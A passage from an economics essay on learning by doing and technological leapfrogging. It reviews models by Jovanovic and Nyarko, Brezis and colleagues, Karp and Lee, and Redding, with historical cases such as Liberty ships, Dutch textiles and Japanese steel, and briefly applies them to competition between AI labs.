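These results count against Young's model, which relies on transfer between advanced goods, and fit the leapfrogging models better. However, low transfer only removes the incumbents' head start. In memory chips, incumbents began each new generation roughly level with newcomers, and four incumbents kept up every time, so a newcomer needed some further advantage to overtake them.

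### The case of the Liberty ships

Economists who omit other causes of rising productivity from their estimates attribute the effects of those causes to experience. The best-known example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years (Thompson 1999). Because the yards built so many ships of a single class, economists could plausibly attribute the rapid rise in output per worker to experience.

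Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment and found that the estimated rate of learning depended on whether he included this new data on capital. He also found that the yards had achieved part of the productivity gain by building worse ships. In an earlier version, Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose as capital per worker increased and as quality fell. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

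An estimate that omits capital can overstate the learning rate. Suppose output per worker doubles while cumulative output rises eightfold. If all of the gain came from experience, the learning rate would be about 21%. If capital per worker also doubled, and that alone raised output per worker by 23%, the learning rate would be about 15%.

The objection is weaker against some of the other estimates. Lockheed used the same plants throughout, and its labour costs rose after the 112th plane, which new machinery would hardly explain. The large fall in defects at the car plant took only eight weeks. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for the possibility that costs simply fell with time, the average learning rate dropped only from 20% to 18%, and spillovers were still a little under 0.3. The estimates for particular generations were less stable, with the rate falling from 18% to 1% for 1-megabit chips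 and rising from 19% to 32% for 4-megabit chips. The average is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one chip. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on what firms spent on research during production, so some of the apparent learning from a firm's own output may have come from that research.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve for chips to deliberate work to raise yields, whereas most earlier studies had treated it as a by-product of production volume. If that is right, a follower can learn faster by hiring more engineers, and a leader that stops paying for this work will stop improving, however many chips it makes. A learning rate of around 20% still fairly describes how fast costs fall as experience grows, but it overstates how fast they would fall from output alone.

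### Why learning slows down

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, model how experience raises productivity and why the gains shrink. A worker chooses a setting, such as the speed of a production line, without knowing the best one. The best setting varies from day to day around an average, and each day's result gives the worker some information about that average. The worker uses it to update an initial belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

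Let u be the worker's initial uncertainty about the average, measured as a variance, and v the variance of the daily fluctuations. After n trials the remaining uncertainty is

x = uv / (v + nu)

and the expected efficiency of a job with N separate tasks is

A(1 − x − v)ᴺ

where A is the efficiency of a worker who gets every setting exactly right. As n grows, x shrinks to zero and learning stops, although the fluctuations remain. Because a mistake in one task reduces the value of all the others, jobs with more tasks offer larger gains and take longer to learn. If u and v are both 0.2, for example, a one-task job improves by a third in the long run, and half of that gain comes after the first trial. A job with six tasks improves more than fivefold, with only a third of the gain after the first trial.

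Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted this model to twelve learning curves. In a simulation of air traffic control, 115 students landed an average of 11 planes in their first five-minute trial and 53 in their last. Productivity at a new steel-finishing operation roughly tripled in two years, and half of the gain took eight months. Workers in a munitions factory and at three Western Electric plants improved much less and had little left to learn after a few weeks or months. The model fit worst for doctors learning to widen blocked coronary arteries. Their success rate rose from a little over half to nearly three-quarters, but so slowly that Jovanovic and Nyarko had to divide the operation into an easy part and a hard part with 50 tasks.

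Across the curves, the activities with the most to learn generally took longest and had the largest estimated number of tasks (N). But this estimate is an unreliable measure of complexity. When Jovanovic and Nyarko also required the model to match the differences among the air traffic students, N rose from 6 to 77 and the curve fitted almost equally well.

Their formula assumes that learning is bounded, so a good fit does not prove that it is. The Western Electric data are better evidence. In one plant, newly hired workers raised their output by 42.5% between the first and second months, but by only 1% between the fifth and sixth. If each month is treated as adding equally to experience, a Wright-type curve with the same initial gain would still have risen by about 10% between the fifth and sixth months. Routine work of this kind seems to have the ceiling that Young assumed.

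A whole firm need not reach a ceiling, because people who have learned one task move on to another, as the economist Zvi Griliches noted in a published comment on the paper. He also doubted that learning explains much of the difference in productivity between firms. If it did, firms that were behind should catch up as they learned, but he saw hardly any convergence even within narrowly defined industries. He suspected other causes, including differences in research, market power and the quality of workers. So a lead that has lasted for years is poor evidence that experience created it.

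### How the estimates compare

All four quantities are unknown for AI labs. Estimating a learning rate from the fall in training costs would also require a measure of the labs' experience.

| Setting | Learning rate | Spillover from rivals | Transfer to the next product | Decay of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (Irwin and Klenow) | About 20% | About 0.3 of a unit of own output | 36% and 13% in two cases; little or none established in the others | Not estimated |
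| L-1011 airliner (Benkard) | 36%, on experience that decays | Not estimated | 70%, to a variant of the same plane | 39% a year, disputed |
| Car plant (Levitt and colleagues) | About 19%, in defects | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated; workers did not hold most of the knowledge |
| Liberty ships (Thompson) | Depends on the treatment of capital | Not given | Not given | Much lower than first reported |
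| AI labs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

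## How a new technology lets a lagging country overtake

If little of a leader's experience carries over to a new technology, that alone only puts the leader level with newcomers. Brezis and colleagues explain how the leader can end up behind. Long experience makes the leader so productive with the old technology that switching to the new one would lower its productivity at first. A poorer country with lower wages can use the new technology profitably straight away, and with practice it becomes more productive than the leader.

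### Two countries and two goods

The model has a leader and a follower with equal workforces, L, and labour is the only input. A worker in either country can grow one unit of food, and that productivity never changes. Both countries can also make manufactures. Manufacturing productivity, A, rises with the country's own past manufacturing output, K, but by less and less as the technology matures. Learning is external to firms, so all firms in a country are equally productive, but none learns from abroad.

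Brezis and colleagues call the assumption about borders crucial. They defend it by arguing that people pass on practical know-how mostly through personal contact, and they cite geographers who found that innovative industries thrive in districts where people meet face to face. Spillovers between memory-chip makers in different countries are evidence against the assumption.

Consumers in both countries spend a share m of their income on manufactures and the rest on food. Because m is more than one half, the leader grows no food and puts its whole workforce into manufactures. If both countries grew food, their wages would be equal, and the leader, being more productive, would make all the world's manufactures. That would take 2mL workers, which is more than the L workers the leader has.

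Suppose that the follower grows only food. If the world spends E in total, the leader's workers earn all the spending on manufactures and the follower's workers earn the rest:

WL = mE

W*L = (1 − m)E

W / W* = m / (1 − m)

If m is 0.6, the leader's wage is 1.5 times the follower's. The formula does not include productivity, so the wage ratio stays the same as the leader learns. Manufactures become cheaper, and real wages rise by the same percentage in both countries. But the follower gains no manufacturing experience, so the productivity gap widens.

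This pattern requires the leader to be at least 1.5 times as productive in manufactures as the follower. With a smaller advantage, the follower's low wages would let it make some manufactures too, and the wage ratio would fall to the ratio of the two productivities.

### A technology that only the follower adopts

Now a new technology arrives. It is more productive than the old one for producers with equal experience of each, but experience with the old is no help in using it. Let A1(K1) be the leader's present productivity with the old technology and A2(0) a beginner's productivity with the new one. The leader's firms pay the same wages whichever they use, so they reject the new technology if

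A2(0) < A1(K1)

The follower's firms have to match the leader's price. Their labour costs W*/A2(0) per unit and the leader's costs W/A1(K1), so they adopt the new technology if

A2(0) / A1(K1) > (1 − m) / m

Suppose m is 0.6 and the leader's productivity is 10. For the follower to adopt a new technology, the technology's starting productivity must be above two-thirds of 10, or about 6.7. A technology that starts at 7 would raise the leader's unit cost by 43%, so the leader's firms reject it, but the follower's firms can use it to undercut them by about 5%. If the technology started at 6, the follower's goods would cost 11% more than the leader's, and nobody would adopt it, however productive it might later become.

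The outcome also depends on when the technology arrives. If a technology with a starting productivity of 7 had appeared when the leader's productivity was only 6, the leader would have switched to it. When the leader's productivity is between 7 and 10.5, only the follower adopts it. Above 10.5, the leader is so productive with the old technology that the new one is unprofitable even at the follower's low wages.

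The leader's firms may know that the new technology will eventually be cheaper. But a firm that switched now would pay 43% more per unit, and the experience it gained would help its competitors as much as itself. Even if it expected all the others to switch immediately, it would do better to wait until their experience had made the new technology cheaper than the old one. Every firm faces the same choice, so none of them switches. In this model only a government can treat the early losses as an investment, and Brezis and colleagues suggest that a well-informed one might make the country better off by rewarding early adoption.

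### The reversal

When the follower adopts the technology at 7, the leader's wage drops from 1.5 to 1.43 times the follower's. Very few workers move at first. The number of the follower's workers who grow food is

(1 − m)L(A1/A2 + 1)

where A2 is the follower's productivity with the new technology. At the start this comes to 97% of its workforce, so only 3% make manufactures. But those few learn quickly because the technology is new, while the leader has little left to learn about the old one. The table continues the illustration on the assumption that the leader's productivity stays at 10.

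| Follower's productivity in manufactures | Leader's wage ÷ follower's wage | Follower's workers in manufactures | Leader's workers in manufactures | Leader's real wage (before = 100) | Follower's real wage (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 1.50 | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 3% | 100% | 98 | 103 |
| 8.5 | 1.18 | 13% | 100% | 91 | 116 |
| Just under 10 | 1.00 | 20% | 100% | 85 | 128 |
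| Just over 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 20% | 85 | 128 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 85 | 191 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 100% | 0% | 101 | 227 |

The leader's real wage falls by 15% even though its workers are as productive as ever, because its manufactures trade for less and less of the follower's food. Wages change gradually, but trade reverses all at once when the follower's productivity passes 10. The follower then puts its whole workforce into manufactures, and 80% of the former leader's workers have to grow food. When the follower's productivity reaches 15, the former leader stops making manufactures.

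Once the new leader's productivity is close to 20, manufactured goods are so cheap that the former leader's real wage recovers. From then on, the former leader's workers are better off than before they lost the lead, though still much poorer than the new leader's. The new leader now pays high wages and has long experience with one technology, so the next breakthrough may reverse the ranking again.

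Partial spillovers of experience across the border would not prevent the reversal. At the moment of overtaking, the follower is as productive with the new technology as the leader is with the old. If the leader's firms had picked up only part of the follower's experience, they would still be less productive with the new technology than with the old, so they would reject it. But they might adopt it later and stay much closer behind than the table shows. Earlier spillovers in the old technology could also make overtaking less likely by narrowing the wage gap that the follower relies on.

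### The four conditions

Brezis and colleagues state four conditions for leapfrogging:

1. Wage costs in the leading nation must be much higher than in its potential challengers.
2. The new technology must at first seem unproductive, compared with the old one, to experienced producers.
3. Experience with the old technology must not be too useful in the new one.
4. The new technology must ultimately hold out the possibility of a substantial gain in productivity over the old.

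The first two conditions require the new technology to be poor enough for the leader to reject and good enough for the follower to use. A larger wage gap widens the range of starting productivities that meet both conditions. With a wage ratio of 1.5, the starting productivity must lie between 6.7 and 10. With a ratio of 3 it could be as low as 3.3, and with a ratio of 1.1 it would have to be above 9.1.

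The third condition fails if the leader's old experience gives it a starting productivity above 10 in the new technology, because the leader then switches to the new technology at once. The fourth is certain to hold if each technology has a productivity ceiling and the next technology's ceiling is higher, so the country that adopts the new technology will eventually overtake. Nobody can observe a ceiling in advance, so firms had to choose without information that historians now have.

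### The Dutch, the British and the Americans

The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose figures Brezis and colleagues reproduce, estimated that output per head in 1700 was about 53% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain. By 1820 Britain was about 14% ahead. Wages seem to have differed as the model requires, since Adam Smith reported in 1776 that they were said to be higher in Holland than in England.

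The clearest evidence comes from textiles, which Brezis and Krugman discuss in their paper on cities. Leiden and Haarlem dominated the finishing and dyeing of woollen cloth, but they took no part in the 18th-century shift to machine-spun cotton. Between 1700 and 1795, Leiden's output of woollen pieces fell by 94%. Its population fell by about half over the century, while Manchester's rose from 8,000 to 84,000. Amsterdam, which didn't depend on textiles, grew slightly, which suggests the loss of one skill more than a general Dutch decline.

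Neither paper measures how productive Dutch workers would have been with early cotton machinery, so the case illustrates the model but doesn't test its main inequality. Low wages also can't explain why the industry developed in England, since many other countries were poorer.

Maddison thought that an overvalued currency contributed to the Dutch decline, and later to the British one. Brezis and colleagues take this as support for their model, because an overvalued currency makes a country's labour expensive, just as high wages do. But Maddison's view fits Krugman's earlier model just as well, and that model involves no new technology.

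The case of Britain and the United States is weaker. Britain was about 27% ahead in output per head in 1870, and the United States was 53% ahead by 1950. Brezis and colleagues name no technology that American firms adopted and British firms rejected. The first condition is doubtful too, because historians generally think American workers already earned more than British ones.

In the same paper they wrote that the United States might be losing its lead to Japan, whose output per head had risen from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979. *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa, 2014) cites two economic historians who also argued, in 1992, that American technological leadership had begun to slip. Japan's growth slowed soon afterwards, and its output per head never passed America's at comparable prices. The figures up to 1979 could not show whether Japan was leapfrogging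 or only catching up.

### The oxygen furnace in steel

Japan overtook the United States in steel, a change that Lee and Ki (2017) date to 1980 in *Rise of latecomers and catch-up cycles in the world steel industry*. The new technology was the basic oxygen furnace, which refines iron into steel in a quarter to a fifth of the time the older open-hearth furnace needs. Both countries had to import it from Austria. *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) reports that Japanese firms adopted it early and improved it, while American firms kept to their existing methods.

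*The Effects of New Technology on Productivity* (Kobayashi 2022) estimates the productivity of Japanese steel furnaces in the 1950s and 1960s. When Japan introduced the oxygen furnace in 1957, the new furnace was only about as productive as the open hearth, and its results varied widely. It then became steadier and more productive, and improvements in its operation accounted for more than 60% of the industry's productivity growth. By the 1970s, oxygen furnaces made about 80% of Japan's crude steel. The oxygen furnace closely resembles the new technology in the model, which starts with no clear advantage and improves quickly with use.

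Other differences between the two countries could explain why the Americans were slower. The Japanese government stopped its steelmakers from bidding against each other for the Austrian licence by letting one company sign the contract and the others buy sublicences. As a result, Japanese firms paid 0.36 cents per ton of steel, while American firms paid 15 to 25 cents. Japanese output also grew from about 13 million tons in 1957 to over 100 million in 1973, so firms could install oxygen furnaces in new steelworks without scrapping old equipment. A firm with plenty of working open hearths had a reason to wait even if its workers' experience gave it no advantage, which the model can't represent because it doesn't include equipment.

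The order in which Japanese plants switched is harder to reconcile with the model. Nakamura and Ohashi (2008), in *Effects of Technology Adoption on Productivity and Industry Growth*, found that more productive plants were more likely to adopt the new furnace. If skill with the old technology put firms off the new one, the best open-hearth plants should have been the last to change. Plants tended to switch just after their productivity with the old furnaces had peaked, which suggests that the decision depended on how much they could still improve. Nakamura and Ohashi also attribute a slowdown in the industry's productivity and its later growth mainly to the new furnace. Japanese steelmakers apparently accepted a temporary loss of productivity, which firms in the model never do.

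South Korea later overtook Japan in steel without a new technology of its own. The steelmaker POSCO could have adopted continuous casting in the early 1970s but lacked the skill to use it, so it learned on mature technology imported from Japan. After the second oil shock, a slump made established steelmakers more willing to sell their best equipment cheaply, and POSCO bought it for a second mill. POSCO's output passed Nippon Steel's in 1998.

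### Changes of leadership in six industries

Lee and Malerba compare the steel, mobile phone, memory chip, camera, regional jet and wine industries. They count eleven changes of industrial leadership, two cases in which a leader kept its position and one in which a former leader regained it. They explain the changes by "windows of opportunity" and by how well leaders and latecomers respond to them. These windows may come from a new technology, a shift in demand or public policy.

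By their accounts, new technology played an important part in seven of the eleven changes: both in mobile phones, both in memory chips, both in cameras and the first in steel. The other four had different causes. In regional jets, for example, American airlines had agreed with their pilots' unions that subcontracted pilots would not fly aircraft with more than 50 seats. Bombardier of Canada made a 50-seat jet and passed its European rivals. When the airlines and unions relaxed the limit in the 2000s, demand moved to larger aircraft and Embraer of Brazil passed Bombardier. Since Lee and Malerba set out to explain changes of leadership, their cases can't show how often leaders keep their position.

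Some of the seven technological cases also fit the model badly. Motorola lost the lead in mobile phones to Nokia in 1998 after it kept investing heavily in analogue phones. By then many countries had adopted digital standards because they worked better. In the model, a firm rejects a new technology only while it performs worse than the old one. Motorola seems instead to have wrongly believed that its customers would accept whatever technology it chose. Nokia's opening came from standards and changing demand rather than low wages. Europe supported a single digital standard while the United States supported several, and individuals had begun to buy phones that had once sold mainly to businesses.

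Lee and Malerba argue that low wages help latecomers enter an industry but rarely make them leaders, because becoming a leader takes years of building up skill. A follower still needs some advantage to survive while it is inexperienced. In the 1993 model that advantage is low wages, but in these industries it was often something else, such as a cheap licence, a favourable standard or a slump in equipment prices.

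Cameras give the best evidence on whether experience transfers to a new technology, because the same firms faced two new technologies. Japanese makers such as Canon and Nikon led in film cameras with a single-lens reflex design, in which a mirror shows the photographer the view through the lens. When cameras became digital, only the sensor, storage and display were really new, and Japanese firms and their suppliers already knew a good deal about these. They adopted digital technology and kept their lead for more than two decades. The later mirrorless camera made much more of their experience obsolete. Sony, Panasonic and Samsung, until then minor producers, committed to it early and took a large part of the market.

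The third condition predicts this, though it is easier to judge how much experience a technology made obsolete once the winner is known. Two of the three challengers were also Japanese, so a gap in national wages can't have been the reason.

Samsung has led in memory chips since 1993 by developing new generations itself. Lee and Malerba attribute its lead to its growing skill and to two market changes that favoured established firms: technical standards multiplied, and making one type of memory began to lower the cost of making another.

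Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017), in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*, simulate such industries. Latecomers tend to take over when a new technology is very disruptive and incumbents stick with the old one. If the disruption is smaller, the latecomers' advance stalls, and if incumbents are less tied to the old technology, the leader stays ahead. The simulation can also produce shared leadership or the return of an old leader. But the researchers built it to reproduce the history of mobile phones and memory chips, so its match with that history is not independent evidence for the theory.

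### Old cities and new ones

Brezis and Krugman think their theory fits cities better than nations. Cities specialise more, so a single new technology can threaten a whole local economy, and they compete directly with each other for workers and investment. A leading city is handicapped by its size as well as its wages. A large city has to bring food from further away, which raises food prices and land rents. A small new city avoids these costs, so workers there can live equally well on lower money wages, which let its firms start with a less productive technology.

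In a numerical example, the old city's productivity is 0.98, close to its ceiling of 1, when a technology with a ceiling of 1.5 appears. Beginners with the new technology have a productivity of 0.75, about 24% below the old city's. A small new city adopts it anyway. Because people can move between cities, the old city loses some of its workers immediately and more as the new city gains experience. In the end, the new city has four-fifths of the workforce.

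American steel is a possible modern example. Between 1975 and 1987 the number of large integrated mills fell from 47 to 24, while companies opened 50 minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Few of the new mills were in the old steel centres. Greater Pittsburgh lost about 11% of its population between 1970 and 1990, while the combined population of American metropolitan areas grew by 41%. However, minimills usually locate near supplies of scrap, and imports and rival materials were also hurting the old mills, so high rents and wages in the old centres explain at most part of the decline.

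### Cycles without breakthroughs

In Brezis and colleagues' model, each change of leadership requires a breakthrough that the model does not explain. Furukawa wanted to explain why leadership has changed so often in history, and built a model in which it can alternate for ever without such breakthroughs. Two countries, identical except that one starts with more knowledge, do research and make goods. The leader's wages are higher, so its firms move the production of their new goods to the follower, which learns from making them. If research is profitable enough, the follower also does some of its own, so it gains knowledge from both production and research, while the leader gains it only from research.

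The follower can pass the leader only if it does its own research. Learning from the leader's inventions isn't enough, however well the follower does it, because the leader has already learned from them too. Furukawa calls this overtaking leapfrogging, but it differs from leapfrogging in the 1993 model because Furukawa's leader never turns down a new technology.

Let s be the share of a foreign innovation's value for learning that the follower captures, g the growth of the leader's knowledge in one period, and F the profitability of research. Leadership alternates for ever only if

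s > 2(1 + g) / (1 + F)

F is the profit margin over cost multiplied by how much people value income one period ahead relative to income today. Furukawa treats a period as about 20 years and values income that far ahead at 0.7 of income today. The follower does research only if F is greater than 1, which at 0.7 requires prices about 2.4 times cost. Furukawa concedes that this ratio is above the average for industry and not very likely.

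Lasting cycles require even higher margins. If the leader's knowledge grows by 2% a year, g is about 0.5, so F must exceed 2 even if the follower learns everything it can from the leader's innovations. Prices would then have to be almost four times cost. This calculation is only illustrative, but it makes outside breakthroughs a more plausible explanation than Furukawa's cycle for most changes of leadership.

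## When expertise makes switching unattractive

In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, experience benefits every firm in a country, so no firm will accept losses to gain it. An AI lab, by contrast, keeps much of what it learns. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, studied a single producer that keeps all of it, and found that a novice can still overtake an expert. The expert is so productive with its present technology that switching would lower its output, so it may keep that technology and eventually stop growing. The novice has less to lose by switching and may do so repeatedly. The model leaves out wages, prices and rivals, so only the expert's skill with its present technology holds it back.

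### The switching decision

As in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model of learning curves, the producer has to choose a setting without knowing the best one, and each use of the technology reduces its uncertainty. That uncertainty is now v. (In the earlier formula it was x, and v stood for the random fluctuations.) A perfectly informed producer has v = 0 and an expected output of k, which is below 1 because of those fluctuations. Any other producer can expect

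k − v

A newer technology is g times as productive for a producer that knows both equally well. But knowledge of the old technology carries over only in part, so a switch changes the producer's uncertainty from v to

av + s

Here a is the share of the old uncertainty that remains, and s is new uncertainty that no amount of experience with the old technology could have removed. The switch costs nothing else. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, restate the decision of a myopic producer, one that considers only its output in the current period. It switches if

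g(k − av − s) > k − v

Extra skill that adds one unit to output with the old technology adds ag units with the new one. So if ag is less than 1, an expert may refuse to switch when a novice would. If ag is more than 1, experts switch first.

Karp and Lee ran a simulation in which the fluctuations have a variance of 0.3, so k = 0.7, with a = 0.5, s = 0.25 and g = 1.5. The condition becomes

1.5(0.45 − 0.5v) > 0.7 − v

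which holds if v is above 0.1. An expert with v = 0.05 would earn 0.65 with the old technology and about 0.64 with the new one, so it stays. A novice with v = 0.3 would earn 0.40 with the old and 0.45 with the new, so it switches.

After each period, the producer's uncertainty falls from v to 0.3v / (0.3 + v). The novice's uncertainty rises to 0.4 when it switches and falls to 0.17 after one period's use. That is still above 0.1, so it switches again. (This example and the other calculations in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

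| Period | Expert's technology | Expert's output | Novice's technology | Novice's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.65 | Second | 0.45 |
| 2 | First | 0.66 | Third | 0.82 |
| 3 | First | 0.66 | Fourth | 1.25 |
| 4 | First | 0.67 | Fifth | 1.88 |

The novice never becomes good at using any technology. Its uncertainty before each switch settles at about 0.16, so it never stops switching. It gets only a little over half of what a perfectly informed producer could get from each technology. It still overtakes the expert because the technologies improve faster than the expert does.

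The result depends on a rule that producers can move up only one technology at a time. If the expert could skip one, its output would rise to 0.70 immediately, so it would switch. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, concede that the rule doesn't explain why producers can't skip. One practical reason is that nobody can adopt a technology before it has been invented.

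### What happens as transfer improves

Suppose that a complete outsider has an uncertainty of 0.5 about every technology. A producer's uncertainty after a switch can then be a weighted average of its own uncertainty about the old technology and the outsider's:

av + (1 − a) × 0.5

The parameter a measures how much carries over after a switch, from nothing at a = 0 to everything at a = 1. With a = 0.5, the formula gives the example's 0.5v + 0.25. The table shows what the same expert and novice would earn in their first period after switching.

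| Transfer (a) | Expert's output if it switches (0.65 if it stays) | Novice's output if it switches (0.40 if it stays) | Who switches, if both are myopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.42 | Novice |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.45 | Novice |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.48 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.54 | Both |

Only the novice switches when transfer is between about 0.33 and 0.52. Below that range, even the novice knows too much about the old technology to give it up. A complete outsider always starts with the new technology, because it would earn 0.3 with it and 0.2 with the old one, whatever the transfer. By its second period it earns at least 0.77, more than an expert that stayed with the old technology. So when transfer is low, a lab with no experience is a greater threat to the leader than a lab with some.

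When transfer is high enough for both to switch, the expert keeps its lead, but the lead shrinks quickly. At a transfer of 0.6, the novice's output is 32% below the expert's in the first period and only 5% below in the second. Each switch makes some of the expert's extra knowledge obsolete, and both producers approach the same level of uncertainty.

A leader can keep a lasting advantage if ag is more than 1. Suppose that a = 0.8 and s = 0.2. The expert switches at once, while the novice must practise with the old technology for one period before switching is worthwhile. After that, both switch every period, and the novice always stays one technology behind. In the 1994 paper, Jovanovic and Nyarko suggested that a would be high for computer chips, because each generation builds on the one before. But the measured transfer between generations of memory chips was mostly low, so experience with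 one technology may not help with the next, even when the next clearly builds on it.

### Why patience prevents overtaking

The expert in the example gives up a lot of future output to avoid a 2% loss today. Karp and Lee therefore let producers look ahead, with β as the weight a producer gives to output one period ahead relative to output now. A myopic producer has β = 0. They prove that overtaking can still happen if β is slightly above zero, but never happens if producers are patient enough.

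The reason is that each technology has a ceiling, while the series of technologies has none. A producer that stays for ever earns at most k in each period, which is worth

k / (1 − β)

Now consider a producer that switches in every period and has settled at its long-run level of uncertainty. Its output after the next switch is gW, where W is what it gets from a technology of productivity 1, and its output then grows by a factor of g each period. This is worth

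gW / (1 − βg)

In the example W is about 0.37, so gW is 0.56. If β is 0.5, staying is worth at most 1.4 and switching for ever is worth 2.2. An expert knows more than this producer at the start, so it can do at least as well by switching. As β approaches 1/g, or two-thirds in the example, the value of switching for ever grows without limit.

Karp and Lee also show that a patient producer switches whenever a myopic one would, and usually in other cases too. When a patient producer is only just willing to switch, switching lowers its current output, whereas a myopic producer's expected output never falls, as Jovanovic and Nyarko show. Jovanovic and Nyarko had already found in 1994 that overtaking can occur only if producers are impatient, but Karp and Lee did not learn of this until they had finished their analysis.

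Suppose, for simplicity, that only one new technology is available. With a transfer of 0.5, as in the original example, the expert is patient enough to switch if β is above about 6%. Almost any firm would be that patient, so the example is a poor guide to when real leaders lose. The threshold rises to 30% at a transfer of 0.4, 52% at 0.2, and 63% with no transfer. Low transfer makes the initial loss larger and delays the gain, so patience matters most when the new technology has least in common with the old.

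### What counts as impatience

The cost of capital is the most direct source of impatience. At a transfer of 0.2, the expert needs a β of at least 52% to switch, so it won't switch if its investors require a return of more than 91% per period. Few investors would ask for that much if a period lasts one year, but if it lasts three years, a required return of 24% a year is enough to keep the expert from switching. A firm that learns slowly therefore needs more patient investors for switching to be worthwhile.

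Karp and Lee make a similar point about poor countries, where inefficient financial markets often make borrowing expensive. High borrowing costs discourage firms from adopting new technologies, which holds back development. But these costs also make overtaking more likely, because skilled firms are less willing to accept a temporary loss. They suggest that cheaper borrowing, or an invention that raises g, could move a stagnant economy into continual innovation, as in the industrial revolution.

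Investors may also set a deadline. At a transfer of 0.2, the expert would earn 0.44, 0.79 and 0.89 in the three periods after a switch, against 0.65, 0.66 and 0.66 if it stayed. Switching therefore earns less in total over two periods but more over three. A lab that has to justify its next funding round with results from the next two periods would stay, even if its managers knew the new technology was better.

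Even a patient firm may be unable to pay for the switch. If the expert's costs are 0.6 per period, it makes a profit of 0.05 by staying and loses about 0.17 in the first period after a switch. To cover that loss, it would need more than three periods' profits in reserve or a willing lender. A newcomer also needs money to survive its first period, when it earns only 0.3. The early funding of AMI Labs suggests that some newcomers can find patient backers. An established lab can often raise money too, but its investors may expect its current revenue to keep growing.

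Fear of losing a race can discourage a lab from switching to a new technology or encourage it to switch. Suppose a lab believes that each period there is a 50% chance the race will be decided, after which its output will be worthless. It then gives the next period a weight of at most 50%, so at a transfer of 0.2 it stays with the old technology. But if it expects the race to be decided in the second period or later, when the new technology will be ahead, fear of losing gives it a reason to switch.

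Producers in these models also know how good the new technology will be, so a lab that doubts whether a new paradigm will work needs more patience than the calculations imply. But the producers can use only one technology at a time, while a lab can put a small team on a new paradigm and keep most of its staff on the old one. This reduces the initial loss, but a small team learns more slowly than the whole lab would.

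### Learning from a rival's switch

Karp and Lee point out that if all producers had the same information, they would make the same decisions and nobody would overtake. They think it more realistic that producers learn only from rivals with more advanced technologies, and learn most when those technologies are close to their own. For example, a colleague's experience with a word processor helps a typist more than it helps someone who writes by hand.

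Even this one-way learning can protect the expert. If the expert in the original example, where the transfer is 0.5, can observe everything the novice learns in its first period with each new technology, it adopts each technology one period after the novice. In the second period the novice is on the third technology and the expert is on the second, but the expert uses its technology better and earns 0.84 to the novice's 0.82. After that the novice is ahead by only about 1%. A leader that watches its rivals closely can therefore stay almost level with them without ever adopting a technology first.

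According to Karp and Lee, Jovanovic and Nyarko found that spillovers change a producer's decision to stay with its current technology only if they reach it while its rival's technology is still similar to its own. For producers that look ahead, the effect of spillovers is uncertain. A producer may switch sooner to remain close enough to learn from the leaders, or delay so that others gain the experience first.

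### When the next technology has yet to be discovered

So far, the next technology has been available to anyone who wanted it. Redding (2002), in *Path Dependence, Endogenous Innovation, and Growth*, studies an economy in which someone has to discover it. Some workers do fundamental research, which may find the next technology, while others make improvements to the present one. A technology's productivity is its basic quality multiplied by S, the accumulated improvements. Only part of S remains useful with the next technology, and Redding calls that part φ(S). If the next technology's basic quality is G times higher, its productivity relative to the present one is

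G × φ(S) / S

Because φ(S) grows more slowly than S, each improvement to the present technology reduces the advantage of the next.

Suppose G = 3 and φ(S) is the square root of S. When S = 1, before any improvements, the next technology would be three times as productive as the present one. When S = 4 it would be 1.5 times as productive, and when S = 9 it would be no better. While the advantage is large, whoever discovers the next technology can charge the full monopoly price. Once the advantage is small enough, competition from the improved old technology holds the price down, so a discovery is worth less and fewer people look for one. If the goods made with the technology account for half the cost of the final product, research begins to fall when S reaches 4.5. It stops before S reaches 9, because the expected profit must make up for the wages that researchers give up.

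Redding uses the term "technological lock-in" for the point at which research stops, but a leader can lose its position well before then. Suppose two countries have made equal improvements to their technologies, but one country's technology is more advanced. If the leader's researchers are unlucky for a long time, its other workers go on improving the present technology, which reduces the reward for research and makes a discovery less likely. If the follower's researchers succeed several times, each discovery makes some of the follower's old improvements obsolete and keeps research attractive. The follower can overtake the leader without copying it, while both still do research.

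Spillovers of fundamental discoveries help the follower in Redding's model, but spillovers of improvements hurt it. Redding thinks discoveries probably spread more easily because they resemble blueprints, while improvements are skills that people have to acquire.

Lock-in need not be permanent. In one version of the model, people improving the old technology occasionally discover the next one by accident. In another, nobody knows in advance how much of S will carry over. Producers then leave a discovery unused if too little of their experience turns out to be useful with it, so successful research may have no immediate effect.

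Redding's main historical example is cotton spinning. Britain built the world's largest cotton industry partly on the spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton invented in 1779. Working the mule took strength and specialised skill. Ring spinning, discovered in 1828, needed little of either. Britain adopted ring spinning much more slowly than the other major producers, and economic historians cite its large supply of skilled mule spinners as one of the main reasons. The example is better evidence for Jovanovic and Nyarko's model than for Redding's, because British firms were slow to adopt a technology that already existed. It provides little evidence about whether skill with the mule discouraged anyone from looking for a better technology.

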